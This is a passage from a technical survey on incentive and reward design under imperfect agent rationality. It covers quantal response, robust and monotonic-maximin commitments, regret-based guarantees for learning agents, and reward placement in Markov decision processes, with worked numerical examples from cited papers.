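At a bonus of 2, the agent splits its choices evenly at every λ. Rahman and colleagues prove more generally that if several responses tie as the follower's best under the standard commitment, a quantal follower divides its choices equally among them. As λ grows, the leader's payoff therefore approaches its average over the tied responses, whereas the strong equilibrium assumes the follower picks the one that is best for the leader.

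A three-target game in Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues' *Monotonic Maximin* (2013) shows how large the difference can be. The defender has one guard, and the standard schedule covers the targets 15%, 64% and 21% of the time, which makes each target worth 1.05 to the attacker. The defender gets about 3.5 if the attacker picks the second target and about −7.5 if it picks either of the others. Under strong Stackelberg theory, the attacker picks the second target, so the schedule is worth 3.5 to the defender. If the attacker picks each target equally often, the defender averages −3.8.

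Changing the commitment slightly to break a tie, the usual defense of optimistic tie-breaking, is not enough against a quantal follower. The ratio between the probabilities of two responses is exp(λ × the difference in their payoffs), so the leader has to create a payoff difference of order 1/λ before the follower's behavior changes much. In the bonus problem, the required increase is small when λ is large; at λ = 100, the designer adds 0.07. This is harder in a security game, where the defender wants the attacker to choose a well-guarded target. Guards make a target less attractive, and removing some to attract the attacker also makes the attack do more damage.

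Rahman and colleagues show that the quantal equilibrium's payoff converges to the strong Stackelberg payoff as λ goes to infinity, provided the leader can get arbitrarily close to that payoff with commitments that leave the follower a single best response. The standard commitment fails to achieve this payoff even in the limit.

### Finding the best commitment

The leader's expected payoff is a smooth function of its commitment, so gradient ascent can be used to improve it. In the standard problem, the payoff jumps whenever the follower's best response changes. But the smooth function is not concave, so gradient ascent may end at a local peak. Černý and colleagues built a family of zero-sum games in which the follower's possible losses grow by a factor of ten from one action to the next. As the leader plays its risky action more often, the follower abandons its actions one at a time, each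 at a different scale, and each change creates a separate peak. They conjecture that a game with n follower actions can have at least n − 1 peaks, and they confirmed this numerically up to n = 100.

The simplest remedy is to climb from many random starting points and keep the best result. In Rahman and colleagues' 16-machine game, at least 49 of every 50 climbs converged, repeated solves agreed to within 0.01, and the whole search took less than a second. Černý and colleagues had much less success with this method on larger games.

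Their alternative, fractional programming, uses the fact that the leader's payoff is one sum of exponentials divided by another. Instead of maximizing the fraction N/D directly, the algorithm guesses a value r and asks whether any commitment makes N − rD at least zero. If one does, the leader can earn r or more. Each answer halves the range that remains. In the bonus problem with λ = 1, the test for r is whether some bonus x satisfies

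(10 − r − x) × exp(x) ≥ r × exp(2)

For r = 5, the left side reaches 54.6 at x = 4 and the right side is 36.9, so the designer can earn at least 5. For r = 6, the left side never exceeds 20.1 and the right side is 44.3, so the designer cannot earn 6. A guess of 5.5 is also too high, and the search converges to 5.33.

Each test is still an optimization problem, but it no longer contains a division. For security games, *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games* (Yang, Ordonez and Tambe, 2012) made the problem convex by replacing each target's coverage with the exponential term in which it appears. Any local optimum of a convex problem is global, so the paper's first algorithm, GOSAQ, can find a commitment arbitrarily close to the best in polynomial time.

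That substitution stops working when guards must follow fixed schedules, as air marshals do, because it turns linear constraints on coverage into curved ones. Their second algorithm, PASAQ, leaves coverage as it is and approximates each curved function with K straight segments. This produces a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of problem with some whole-number variables, and the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/K. In tests on randomly generated games, PASAQ with more than about ten segments achieved almost the same payoff as GOSAQ. It solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 possible guard assignments in under four minutes, and the US Coast Guard's PROTECT patrol system uses it. An earlier algorithm that relied on random restarts found clearly worse schedules, and increasing the restarts from 20 to 100 barely helped.

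In general games, the leader's mixture affects all of the follower's payoffs at once, so the curves are harder to separate. Černý and colleagues' first attempt could not handle more than five leader actions. They then treated each follower payoff as a separate variable, which restored the separation for zero-sum games and some others. In sufficiently large games with the exponential form of quantal response, gradient ascent could not match their solution quality even when it ran 153 times as long. Very small games do not require separating the curves. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, a 2024 paper on game-playing agents, uses the same fractional method but solves each test by trying points on a grid.

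The equilibrium is harder to compute, in principle, in games with several moves. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) proves that computing it is NP-hard when players move in sequence with hidden information, even in zero-sum games.

### The cost of a wrong λ

Suppose the designer believes that λ is 1 and pays 3.67, but the agent's λ is really 4. The designer earns 6.32 instead of 6.92. If the designer believes that λ is 4 and pays 2.83, but the agent's λ is really 1, it earns 4.99 instead of 5.33. With the robust bonus for ε = 1, which is 3, the designer earns 6.87 at λ = 4 and 5.12 at λ = 1, more in both cases than with the bonus tuned to the wrong λ.

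The robust bonus achieves this result because of a lucky choice of ε. With ε = 0.1, the designer would pay 2.1 and earn only 4.73 at λ = 4. Each approach depends on a number that the designer has to estimate, and in this problem a moderate error in either number is tolerable.

A wrong λ can also reverse the leader's strategy. In a game from Černý, Lisý and colleagues' *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games* (2021), the follower can stop at once, which gives the leader a payoff of 18 and the follower 14, or continue. If it continues, the leader can accommodate it, which gives them 12 and 16, or punish it, which almost always gives them −8 and 11. Against a perfectly rational follower, the leader can commit to punishing, and the follower stops.

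| Leader's commitment | Leader earns at λ = 0.33 | Leader earns at λ = 0.83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always punish | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Always accommodate | 14.0 | 13.0 |

At λ = 0.83 the follower defies the threat about 8% of the time, which is rare enough that the leader still gains from making it. At λ = 0.33 the follower defies it 27% of the time, and the leader loses more by carrying out the threat than it gains from making it. Choosing a commitment for the wrong λ lowers the leader's payoff by about 3, whether the leader overestimates or underestimates λ. A designer who relies on a penalty that also lowers their own payoff when imposed therefore needs a much better estimate of λ than one who only sets a bonus.

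Rahman and colleagues ran the largest test of wrong estimates of λ. They built four games by combining two networks, of 8 and 16 machines, with two versions of a public scoring system for the severity of software flaws. In each game, the defender assumed one of six values for the attacker's λ, from 0.5 to 50, and the attacker's actual λ was one of the same six. The quantal commitment earned more than the standard one in all 144 combinations.

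The size of the advantage depends on the ties. In the 16-machine game with the newer severity scores, the standard solution leaves five machines (three identical servers and two gateways) equally attractive to the attacker. The theory predicts a defender payoff of −76.92, which assumes the attacker picks the tied machine that is best for the defender. A quantal attacker attacks all five equally often, and the defender gets about −77.4. The quantal commitment improved on that by 0.03 to 0.49 points, with a mean of 0.19. Under the older scores, nine machines tie, with defender payoffs ranging from −63.1 to −91.7, and the standard commitment falls about 17 points short of the predicted payoff.

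Both commitments place decoys on nearly the same machines. Rahman and colleagues had expected the quantal commitment to spread its decoys more widely, but the advantage came from small changes in the probabilities.

In the 16-machine game, they also tested a fixed commitment designed for λ = 2 against attackers that do not follow the quantal formula. It beat the standard commitment against 12 of 18 attackers, roughly tied against two and lost narrowly against four. It also gained against attackers whose errors follow a normal distribution and against "satisficing" attackers, who accept any target within 0.5 of the best. When a satisficing attacker chose the acceptable target that was worst for the defender, the gain reached 1.08. This attacker is almost exactly the ε-optimal follower assumed by the robust approach.

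The four losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, came from two kinds of attacker. An ε-greedy attacker picks a target at random with probability ε (not a loss of payoff here) and otherwise picks its best target. A level-1 attacker best-responds to a defender who spreads decoys evenly. Both concentrate on a single target. The level-1 attacker happened to choose the one that the standard solution had assumed, so the defender received the full payoff predicted by the theory and hedging had no benefit. A deterministic attacker who chose a tied target that was worse for the defender would reverse the result.

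Rahman and colleagues' headline gain of 46% to 175%, from a separate test of 25 settings of costs and rewards, cannot be reconciled with the payoffs they report elsewhere. They define the gain as the difference between the two commitments' average payoffs, relative to the standard commitment's. For the default 16-machine game, the averages are −77.25 and −77.44, a gain of 0.25%. Yet when they scaled all costs from a quarter of the default to four times it, they reported gains of 84% to 88%, which would put the defender's payoff near −12. The largest gain that can be checked against their published payoffs is about 18%, from roughly −80 to −65.5, in the 16-machine game with the older scores. They describe their absolute margins as modest.

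The simulations support the consistent direction of the advantage better than its size. But Rahman and colleagues compared the quantal commitment only with the standard equilibrium and two crude strategies, placing decoys at random and putting every decoy on the most valuable machine. They did not test a robust Stackelberg commitment, so their results support planning for errors of some kind but don't show that the quantal model is a better way to do so.

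### Guarantees that do not need λ

The robust approach can cover a quantal agent, provided that ε limits the average loss. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has n actions, Lin and Chen show that quantal response is ε-optimal on average with

ε = (1 + log(nλ)) / λ

For ten actions, ε is about 0.08 at λ = 100 but 0.56 at λ = 10, which is more than half the range of possible payoffs. The entropy bound from the first section, (log n)/λ, is tighter, giving 0.02 at λ = 100 and 0.23 at λ = 10. With either bound, the designer must use the randomizing version of the robust guarantee, which has a square-root loss.

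How much the designer loses from this depends heavily on the bound. In the bonus problem at λ = 1, a designer who knows the quantal formula earns 5.33. Payoffs in that problem run from 0 to 10, so Lin and Chen's formula applies with λ = 10, and its result has to be multiplied by ten.

| Bound on the agent's average loss | ε | Bonus | Guaranteed earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and Chen's formula | 4.0 | 7.65 | 0.69 |
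| Entropy bound | 0.69 | 4.35 | 3.98 |
| Exact maximum for two actions | 0.28 | 3.49 | 5.29 |

The last row uses the agent's actual expected loss, (x − 2) / (1 + exp(x − 2)), which is at most 0.28 for any bonus above 2. With that figure, a designer who ignores the shape of the errors loses only 0.04. At λ = 4 the same method guarantees 6.58, compared with 6.92 for a designer who knows the formula. So in this problem, a designer with good data on the agent's average loss can get fairly close to the quantal optimum, while one who relies on a general formula may get an almost worthless guarantee.

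Jiang and colleagues propose monotonic maximin, which does not require a value for λ. It assumes only that the follower is at least as likely to choose a better option as a worse one, and equally likely to choose equally good options. The leader picks the commitment that gives it the highest payoff under the worst follower behavior these assumptions allow. The assumptions hold for quantal response at every λ, mixtures of such agents, and many other kinds of noise.

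For any given commitment, the follower that hurts the leader most spreads its choices evenly over its K best options, for some K. If the follower has n options, the leader needs to compare only n averages, one for each K. Jiang and colleagues also show that a smooth, well-behaved quantal model can come arbitrarily close to each of these patterns, so adding the other usual conditions on such models would not raise the guarantee.

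In the bonus problem, monotonic maximin pays a bonus of exactly 2 and guarantees 4. A larger bonus widens the margin between the options, but the worst case is still an even split, so the guarantee does not improve. The rule uses only the order of the options and ignores the gaps between them, although sensitivity to those gaps is the main thing the quantal model offers a reward designer.

It is more useful when there are several targets. In the three-target game, it covers them 37%, 53% and 10% of the time and guarantees the defender about −3.7, slightly better than the standard schedule's −3.8 and clearly better than the −4.4 from planning for an attacker who may do anything. But this schedule leaves the second and third targets exactly tied for the attacker. If the attacker valued the third target even slightly more than the defender thinks, the rule would allow it to attack that target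 every time, and the defender would get −8.8.

Jiang and colleagues simulated attackers who choose the behavior that is worst for the defender among those the rule allows. In games with six targets, three guards and unrelated payoffs, their method, monotonic maximin, gave the defender an average payoff of 0.37. A quantal commitment with the best λ they tried gave 0.10, and the standard equilibrium gave 0.03. Monotonic maximin necessarily does best in this test because it optimizes against exactly these attackers. Comparing the other methods' predicted payoffs with their actual ones is more informative. In games with 12 targets and six guards, the standard equilibrium had a predicted payoff of 4.09 and an actual payoff of −0.05, while the quantal commitment had a predicted payoff of 0.67 and an actual payoff of 0.05. When Jiang and colleagues added noise to the attacker's payoffs, monotonic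 maximin's lead shrank, and with enough noise it disappeared.

The method is also slow, because the leader's commitment changes the ranking and there are n! possible rankings. With ten targets it took 446 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds to compute the standard equilibrium. A more cautious version, which assumes only that the best target is at least as likely to be chosen as any other, handled 70 targets in under two seconds.

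### What noisy choices reveal

So far the leader has known the follower's payoffs. If it does not, errors can help it to learn them. A perfect agent that chooses task A at a bonus of 3 reveals only that A is worth more to it than the shortcut. The designer would have to keep changing the bonus to find the point where the agent switches. A quantal agent reveals the size of the difference, because

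log(qᵢ / qⱼ) = λ × (Uᵢ − Uⱼ)

where Uᵢ and Uⱼ are the follower's payoffs from options i and j. If λ is 1 and the agent chooses A 73% of the time, the log of 73/27 is about 1, so A is worth 1 more to the agent than the shortcut.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general method. A leader with m actions commits to each in turn and records how often the follower chooses each response. If the leader could see the exact probabilities, m commitments would be enough to recover everything about the follower's payoffs that affects its behavior, however many responses the follower has. Learning from a perfectly rational follower, by contrast, can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

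The method also uncovers options that a perfect follower would never choose. In one example, the follower always gets 0.9 from its first response and 1 from its second. The leader's payoffs are as follows.

| | Follower's first response | Follower's second response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's first action | 100 | 0.9 |
| Leader's second action | −99 | 1.1 |

Against a perfect follower, the leader should play its second action and earn 1.1. But a follower with λ = 8 answers that action with its first response 31% of the time, which lowers the leader's expected payoff to about −30. The leader's first action earns about 32 against the same follower, and it stays better than the second until λ reaches about 69. The leader can't learn from watching a perfect follower how close that follower is to choosing the dangerous first response.

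In practice the leader sees individual choices and has to estimate the probabilities from them. Wu and colleagues show that the number of observations needed grows in inverse proportion to the smallest of these probabilities, so learning becomes slow again when the follower is nearly perfectly rational. At a margin of 1 and λ = 10, the agent takes the shortcut about once in 22,000 choices. A thousand observations would probably include no shortcuts, and the leader would learn only that the margin is comfortable. Learning is also hard when λ is very small, because the agent's choices then barely depend on its payoffs. For a nearly perfectly rational follower, Wu and colleagues change the commitment whenever the follower settles on one response, which brings the payoffs of its options closer together. This helped in their simulations, but less as λ grew.

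The method assumes that the leader knows λ. From choices alone, a leader can recover only λ multiplied by the difference in payoffs. A reward designer can separate the two because it controls part of the payoff in known units. With λ = 1, the earlier agent that privately values the shortcut at an extra 3 does task A 12% of the time at a bonus of 3 and 27% of the time at a bonus of 4. The extra unit of bonus raises the log odds from −2 to −1, so the designer can infer that λ is 1. Extending the line to zero log odds gives a bonus of 5 as the point of indifference, which reveals the private value of 3. Two bonus levels are enough if the quantal formula is right, and a third would test the formula.

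### Options that resemble one another

The quantal formula can mispredict choices when some options are near copies, because the odds between any two options depend only on their own payoffs, whatever else is available. At a bonus of 3 and λ = 1, the formula predicts that the agent takes the shortcut 27% of the time. Adding a second, identical shortcut raises the combined rate for the two shortcuts to 42%. The bonus that maximizes the designer's earnings rises from 3.67 to 4.25, and those earnings fall from 5.33 to 4.75. These predictions may be right for an agent that picks blindly from a list, but not for one that first decides whether to cheat and then how.

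Mai and Sinha (2022), in *Choices are not independent*, apply the nested logit model, a standard correction, to security games. The model sorts the options into groups, or nests, and lets the errors within a group be correlated. A separate parameter for each group controls how far its members count as one option. At one extreme the model reduces to ordinary quantal response, and at the other, adding an exact copy of an option changes nothing. Optimizing against such an attacker is harder, so Mai and Sinha approximate the problem for each group separately and combine the answers by dynamic programming, which builds up a solution in stages.

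Rahman and colleagues name the nested model as their next step because their larger network has many duplicates. Their quantal attacker hits the two gateways 40% of the time because they are two of the five tied machines. Under the nested model, an attacker who treated the three servers as one option and the two gateways as another would hit the gateways half the time, and the standard commitment's shortfall would grow from about 0.5 points to about 0.6.

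A leader can still learn payoffs from such a follower. Ling and Oh's *Learning Attacker Utilities in Nested-Logit Security Games* gives a method whose estimates converge at a similar rate to those for ordinary quantal response. But a designer who uses a nested model has to decide which options the agent treats as alike, and a wrong grouping will distort the predicted error rates just as a wrong λ does.

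## Proofs for agents that learn over repeated rounds

The robust and quantal models both take the agent's errors as given. A learning agent errs because it does not yet know which action has the highest payoff, and it adjusts as it observes payoffs. If the designer and the agent interact over many rounds, theorists can bound the agent's total error without describing how it learns. They do this by bounding its regret, which is how much more payoff it would, in hindsight, have received by following a stated alternative.

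### Two kinds of regret

Ordinary regret compares the agent's total payoff with what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. Swap regret compares it with the most the agent could have earned by replacing each action with another every time it played that action. This comparison is stricter because each action can have a different replacement. An agent is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. It is no-swap-regret if the same is true of its swap regret.

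*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that separates the two. An agent works on a project each round, and the designer pays it a share of a success worth 1. Suppose the designer pays a share of just over two thirds for the first 600 of 1,200 rounds and nothing for the last 600.

| Agent's action | Cost per round | Chance of success | Total payoff, first 600 rounds | Total payoff, last 600 rounds |
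| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1/6 | 1/2 | 100 | −100 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 | 100 | −300 |

Suppose the agent makes full effort in the first half and moderate effort in the second. It gains 100 in the first half and loses 100 in the second, so its total is zero. No single action would have earned more over the whole game, so its regret is zero. But if it had replaced moderate effort with no effort, it would have kept the 100. Its swap regret is therefore 100, or 1/12 per round, and this rate stays the same however long the game is.

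Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that the two notions coincide when the agent has only two actions, so the bonus problem cannot distinguish them. The agent could replace every A with B, replace every B with A, or do both. Either replacement alone means always playing one action, which ordinary regret already covers, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the two gains.

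### A fixed incentive

Lin and Chen reduce the learning problem to the earlier problem of approximate best response. If the designer offers the same incentive in every round, the order of the agent's actions does not matter, so they can treat the action frequencies as one randomized response whose expected loss equals the agent's average regret. An agent with an average regret of ε is therefore a randomizing ε-optimal agent. The square-root guarantee for such agents then gives the designer at least the standard value minus a term of order √(regret/T).

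Suppose the agent's regret in the bonus problem is at most 10√T over T rounds. After 10,000 rounds, its average regret is at most 0.1, and the designer can secure 6.31 per round. After a million rounds, the average is at most 0.01, and the designer can secure 7.44. The shortfall from 8 shrinks only with the fourth root of T, because it depends on the square root of the average regret, which itself shrinks with the square root of T.

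To get this guarantee, the designer needs a bound on the agent's regret, but does not need to know the agent's algorithm or have the power to commit. In Lin and Chen's model, the agent chooses its strategy from past experience before the designer acts, and a designer who repeats one incentive still gets close to the standard value. Adapting to the agent's choices cannot improve the guarantee much, because for any adaptive strategy there is some no-regret algorithm against which the designer gets no more than the robust payoff for a tolerance half as large.

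The guarantee can fail when there are several learning agents. *Playing against no-regret players*, a 2022 paper, constructs a game with two learners in which the designer earns strictly less than the standard value. The designer can still secure a weaker benchmark, which assumes that the learners play a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, the learners' choices may depend on each other.

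### What the designer can gain

Lin and Chen show that a designer facing a no-swap-regret agent can beat the standard value by at most an amount of order (swap regret)/T per round. This holds even if the designer knows the agent's algorithm and changes the incentive every round. They prove it by grouping the rounds according to the action the agent took. In each group, that action must be close to a best response to the group's average incentive, because otherwise the agent would have gained by swapping it for another. The designer therefore can't get much more than the standard value from any group.

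A mistake that barely hurts the agent can hurt the designer badly but can help the designer only a little. The designer can profit from a mistake only by underpaying, and in the bonus problem it then gains only what the agent loses by accepting the low bonus.

The same reasoning applies to any response that falls short of the agent's best by t. The designer could make it a best response by changing the incentive by an amount proportional to t, so it cannot give the designer more than the standard value plus something proportional to t. Averaged over all the agent's responses, the designer's gain over the standard value is at most proportional to the agent's average loss, whether the errors are rare and large or frequent and small.

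These results require the agent to have no private information, although the designer may have some. In auctions and other games where the agent's payoffs depend on a type that only it knows, a designer can sometimes do much better than the standard value, even against a no-swap-regret agent. Lin and Chen also assume that there are finitely many actions, that none is weakly dominated by a mixture of the others, and that there are enough rounds for the average regret to fall below a gap like Gan and colleagues' Δ. If the designer sends signals, the agent must have low regret even compared with choosing the best action for each signal separately.

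### Exploiting a slow learner

When the incentive changes, the agent's overall action frequencies no longer show which incentive it was responding to. A no-regret agent has to do as well as the best single action over the whole history, but it can respond badly while each incentive is in place.

Designers can exploit this if the agent is mean-based, meaning it almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is well behind that of the best action. Deng and colleagues list multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and EXP3 among the standard learning algorithms that are mean-based. They construct a game with a standard value of zero in which the leader earns about 1 per round against any mean-based agent.

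The contract example works the same way. After 600 rounds, moderate and full effort have each built up a total of 100. Once the pay stops, full effort's total falls by 1/2 per round and moderate effort's by only 1/6, so the agent drops to moderate effort and continues until moderate effort's total reaches zero at round 1,200. The designer earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, when it gets a success every other round without paying. The best fixed contract would have earned 400. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when the outcome is simply success or failure, the designer's best plan against a mean-based agent is always to offer one contract for a while and then pay nothing. In some problems the agent also earns more than it would under the best fixed contract.

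This does not work in the bonus problem. If the designer pays 3 for 600 rounds and then nothing, the agent keeps doing task A for another 300 rounds, until its average bonus falls to 2. Over those 900 rounds the designer earns exactly 8 per round on average, the standard value.

The designer also has to know when the game will end. If the contract example continues past round 1,200, the agent stops working, and by round 1,500 the designer's average is back to 1/3, the same as under a fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the possible end dates are spread widely enough, no plan can guarantee even a small percentage gain at every one of them.

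*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that every algorithm without low swap regret is exploitable in some game. In the game used in the proof, the designer has 2ᴺ actions and the agent has N, so the theorem does not show that designers can exploit such algorithms in ordinary problems.

A slow learner can also hurt the designer. If the designer offers no bonus for 1,000 rounds, the shortcut builds up a lead of 2,000. Raising the bonus to 3 lets task A catch up by only 1 per round, so a mean-based agent takes the shortcut for about 2,000 more rounds. The 2023 paper *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* proves that a designer needs exponentially many rounds to get close to the standard value against some mean-based algorithms.

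### Stable policies

A designer who knows only that the agent has low regret cannot tell which near-best response the agent will choose. In *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, Collina, Roth and Shao (2023) look for incentive policies under which this choice hardly affects the designer's payoff. They call a policy stable if every alternative to the agent's best response either lowers the agent's payoff by at least a set margin or leaves the designer nearly as well off.

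In this setting, the outcome also depends on conditions that change from round to round, such as how hard the job is, and neither side knows the probabilities. The designer forecasts the conditions each round and chooses a stable policy for that forecast. An earlier mechanism of this kind relied on the assumption that whenever the agent was nearly indifferent between two actions, the designer was too. Stable policies make that assumption unnecessary.

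A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of the outcome's value. The designer starts with the share that would be best if near-ties broke in the designer's favor, then raises it slightly. An agent with n actions has tied best responses at no more than n − 1 shares, so a small increase is usually enough to give it a clear best response. If the share reaches 100%, the contract is stable because the designer earns nothing whatever the agent does.

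In the contract example, the agent is indifferent at shares of 1/3 and 2/3, and both contracts earn the designer 1/3 per round from a perfect agent that breaks ties in the designer's favor. Raising either share by 0.02 creates a margin of 0.01. The increase costs the designer 0.02 per round at the higher share, where the project always succeeds, but only 0.01 at the lower share, where it succeeds half the time. The lower share is therefore better when the designer needs a margin.

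With stable linear contracts, the designer's average regret over T rounds falls in proportion to T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. Regret is measured against the best fixed contract, allowing for how the agent would have responded to it. The result assumes that the agent has low swap regret for each combination of contract and recommended action, and that its choices don't reveal knowledge the designer lacks about the changing conditions. Collina and colleagues show that low swap regret alone is not enough, even for linear contracts.

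They also prove that some games have no near-optimal stable policy. The faked test discussed earlier under robust commitments has the same problem, because no bonus that makes the agent seek a pass is stable.

### Learning what the agent wants

So far we have assumed that the designer knows the agent's payoffs, at least for a given forecast. A designer that has to learn them while paying the agent has its own regret, usually measured against the best fixed incentive in hindsight. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) proves that this regret can grow linearly with T if the designer knows nothing about how agents respond.

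Their example has three options, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the designer. In each round, one of two types of agent arrives, and the designer cannot tell which. Without an incentive, the first type (40% of agents) chooses the worthless option and the second (60%) chooses the one worth 0.5, so the designer earns 0.3 on average. Both types have the same threshold bonus Δ for switching to the best option, which lies between 0.7 and 0.71. At exactly Δ both types are indifferent, but the first breaks the tie by switching and the second by staying, so the designer earns at least 0.416. With a slightly smaller bonus nobody switches, and with a slightly larger one everybody does, so the designer earns at most 0.3 in either case.

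Each offer shows only whether the bonus was too high or too low. The designer can narrow the range but may never hit the exact number, and every near miss earns over 0.11 less per round than the exact number would. The example is less discouraging than the theorem sounds, because the benchmark of 0.416 requires an exact tie that both types break in the way that suits the designer. Without exact ties, the benchmark would be 0.3, which the designer can earn by offering nothing.

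The designer can learn if it has more information about how agents respond. Liu and colleagues show that if the designer knows how each type responds but not which type will arrive, its regret is of order √T. If the designer does not know the responses but they change gradually with the incentive, its regret is of order (LN)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where N is the number of options and L limits how fast the choice probabilities can change. Quantal response meets this condition with L proportional to λ, so the guarantee weakens as the agent approaches perfect rationality.

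Liu and Ratliff (2024), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, study an agent that is still learning its own payoffs. For each option, the agent adds the offered incentive to its running average payoff, and it picks the option with the highest total except when it explores. The designer cannot see those averages, so it has to search for the smallest incentive that works. If the agent never explores, the designer's regret over T rounds is of order √T. If the agent explores at a rate that falls over time, the regret is of order T^(2/3), compared with T^(11/12) in earlier work on a simpler agent. The algorithm repeats its searches and uses medians to limit the effect of the agent's occasional random choices.

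A patient agent may hide its preferences to get better terms later. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) handles this by delaying the designer's use of what it learns. An agent that values later payoffs less than immediate ones then gains little from misreporting, and the designer's regret is of order √T. The method would not deter an agent that did not discount the future.

Other recent work assumes more capable agents. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, assume that each agent immediately finds its best response. The designer alternates between random test incentives and the incentive its current estimates recommend. Their follow-up, *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), lets the agents affect one another's costs but assumes that they reach the Nash equilibrium under each incentive. The designer's total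 squared error in social cost grows in proportion to √T log T. In both papers the agents optimize perfectly, and the uncertainty comes from noisy measurements or disturbances to the agents' costs. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, uses a similar plan for agents that act over many steps. The designer first estimates which payments change the agents' behavior and then uses those payments.

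### What gradient descent guarantees

Gradient descent is not known to give an ordinary neural network any of these regret guarantees. The algorithms that Lin and Chen name, such as multiplicative weights and EXP3, keep a separate score for each action. Gradient descent has a similar guarantee when the loss is convex in the parameters it adjusts, but a network's loss is generally not convex in its weights. Theorists have proved regret bounds for some very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, but those proofs do not cover most networks in use.

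Even the standard algorithms need a short list of actions. When the designer sends no signals, Lin and Chen's bound on average swap regret is of order n/√T for n actions and T rounds. If we ignore constants, an agent with 1,000 actions would need ten billion rounds to bring the bound down to 0.01, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible answers.

A network can also stop exploring. The agent from the first section that never tries task A loses 1 per round when the bonus is 3, so its average regret stays at 1 no matter how long it trains. Liu and Ratliff's designer can get such an agent to try A by offering more, but only because their agent sees the offer before it acts.

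The smoothness condition holds if training with an entropy term reaches its optimum, because the agent then follows quantal response and its choices change gradually with the reward. No general theorem guarantees that a deep network's training will reach that optimum. A designer therefore has to estimate the average regret by comparing the reward the network collects with that of the best policy anyone has found. If a better policy exists, both this estimate and the tolerance based on it are too low.

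## Reward design for agents that act over many steps

A robot crossing a building or a language model writing an answer makes a long sequence of choices, and each choice affects which ones come next. A reward at one point in the sequence can change what the agent does many steps earlier, so the designer must decide where to put rewards and how large to make them.

The standard model of an agent that acts over many steps is the Markov decision process. It specifies a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the agent in effect plans about ten steps ahead.

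An occupancy measure m records how often a policy takes each action in each state, on average and with later steps discounted. It gives a simple formula for the agent's payoff:

sum over all states s and actions a of m(s, a) × reward(s, a)

The agent cannot choose these frequencies freely, because it can leave a state only as often as it enters that state. The achievable frequencies form a shape with flat faces and corners, and each corner comes from a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. The agent's problem is therefore like a single choice among deterministic policies, and the definitions of best response and ε-optimal response still apply. But a six-by-six grid with four moves per square has 4³⁶ deterministic policies, about 5 × 10²¹, which is too many for a designer to check one by one.

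### A tie that the budget cannot break

In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu and colleagues study a designer who can add rewards x(s) to a few chosen states, up to a total budget C. The problem has two levels:

designer: choose x to maximize the total of m(s, a) over the chosen states

agent: choose m to maximize the total of m(s, a) × (original reward + x(s))

The designer receives a reward of 1, discounted over time, each time the agent visits a chosen state. The motivating example is a network defender who plants fake targets and benefits when an attacker goes for one. Unlike in the bonus problem, spending does not reduce the designer's reward and is limited only by the budget.

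In one example, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid to one of two goals, worth 3 and 2. The designer can put a reward on a square on the way to the second goal, and receives 1 if the agent passes through that square.

| Reward on the square | Agent's payoff, first goal | Agent's payoff, second goal | Designer earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 3.2 | 1 |

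With a budget of 1, the designer can make the agent indifferent but cannot make it strictly prefer the action the designer wants. Standard theory assumes the agent breaks the tie in the designer's favor, which gives the designer a payoff of 1. If the agent breaks it the other way, the designer gets 0. The usual remedy is to offer the agent slightly more, which any budget above 1, such as 1.2, would allow.

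When Wu and colleagues remove one obstacle from the grid, the agent has two equally good routes to each goal, and no reward can give it a unique best response. This tie is harmless because both routes to the second goal pass through the rewarded square. The designer only needs every best response to be equally good for the designer.

Other work on this kind of problem handles ties and errors less fully. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies side payments that help a designer identify an agent's type, but it assumes that every type always best-responds. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several agents, each of which may have more than one optimal policy, but its algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, which may not be the best incentive.

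### Rewards placed well inside the region

Each policy has a region of reward allocations under which it is a best response. An optimal interior-point allocation lies strictly inside the region of a policy that gives the designer the highest possible payoff. Wu and colleagues measure its slack as the largest total amount by which the added rewards can change, in any direction, without leaving the region. In the grid example, the region contains every reward of at least 1, so a reward of 1.2 has a slack of 0.2.

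An allocation strictly inside the region where a policy is a best response protects the designer from unfavorable ties. Suppose that two policies tie at such an allocation, and that one visits the rewarded states more often. If the designer cut every added reward slightly, that policy would lose more than the other and stop being a best response. But a small cut cannot have this effect strictly inside the policy's region, so all tied policies must visit the rewarded states equally often.

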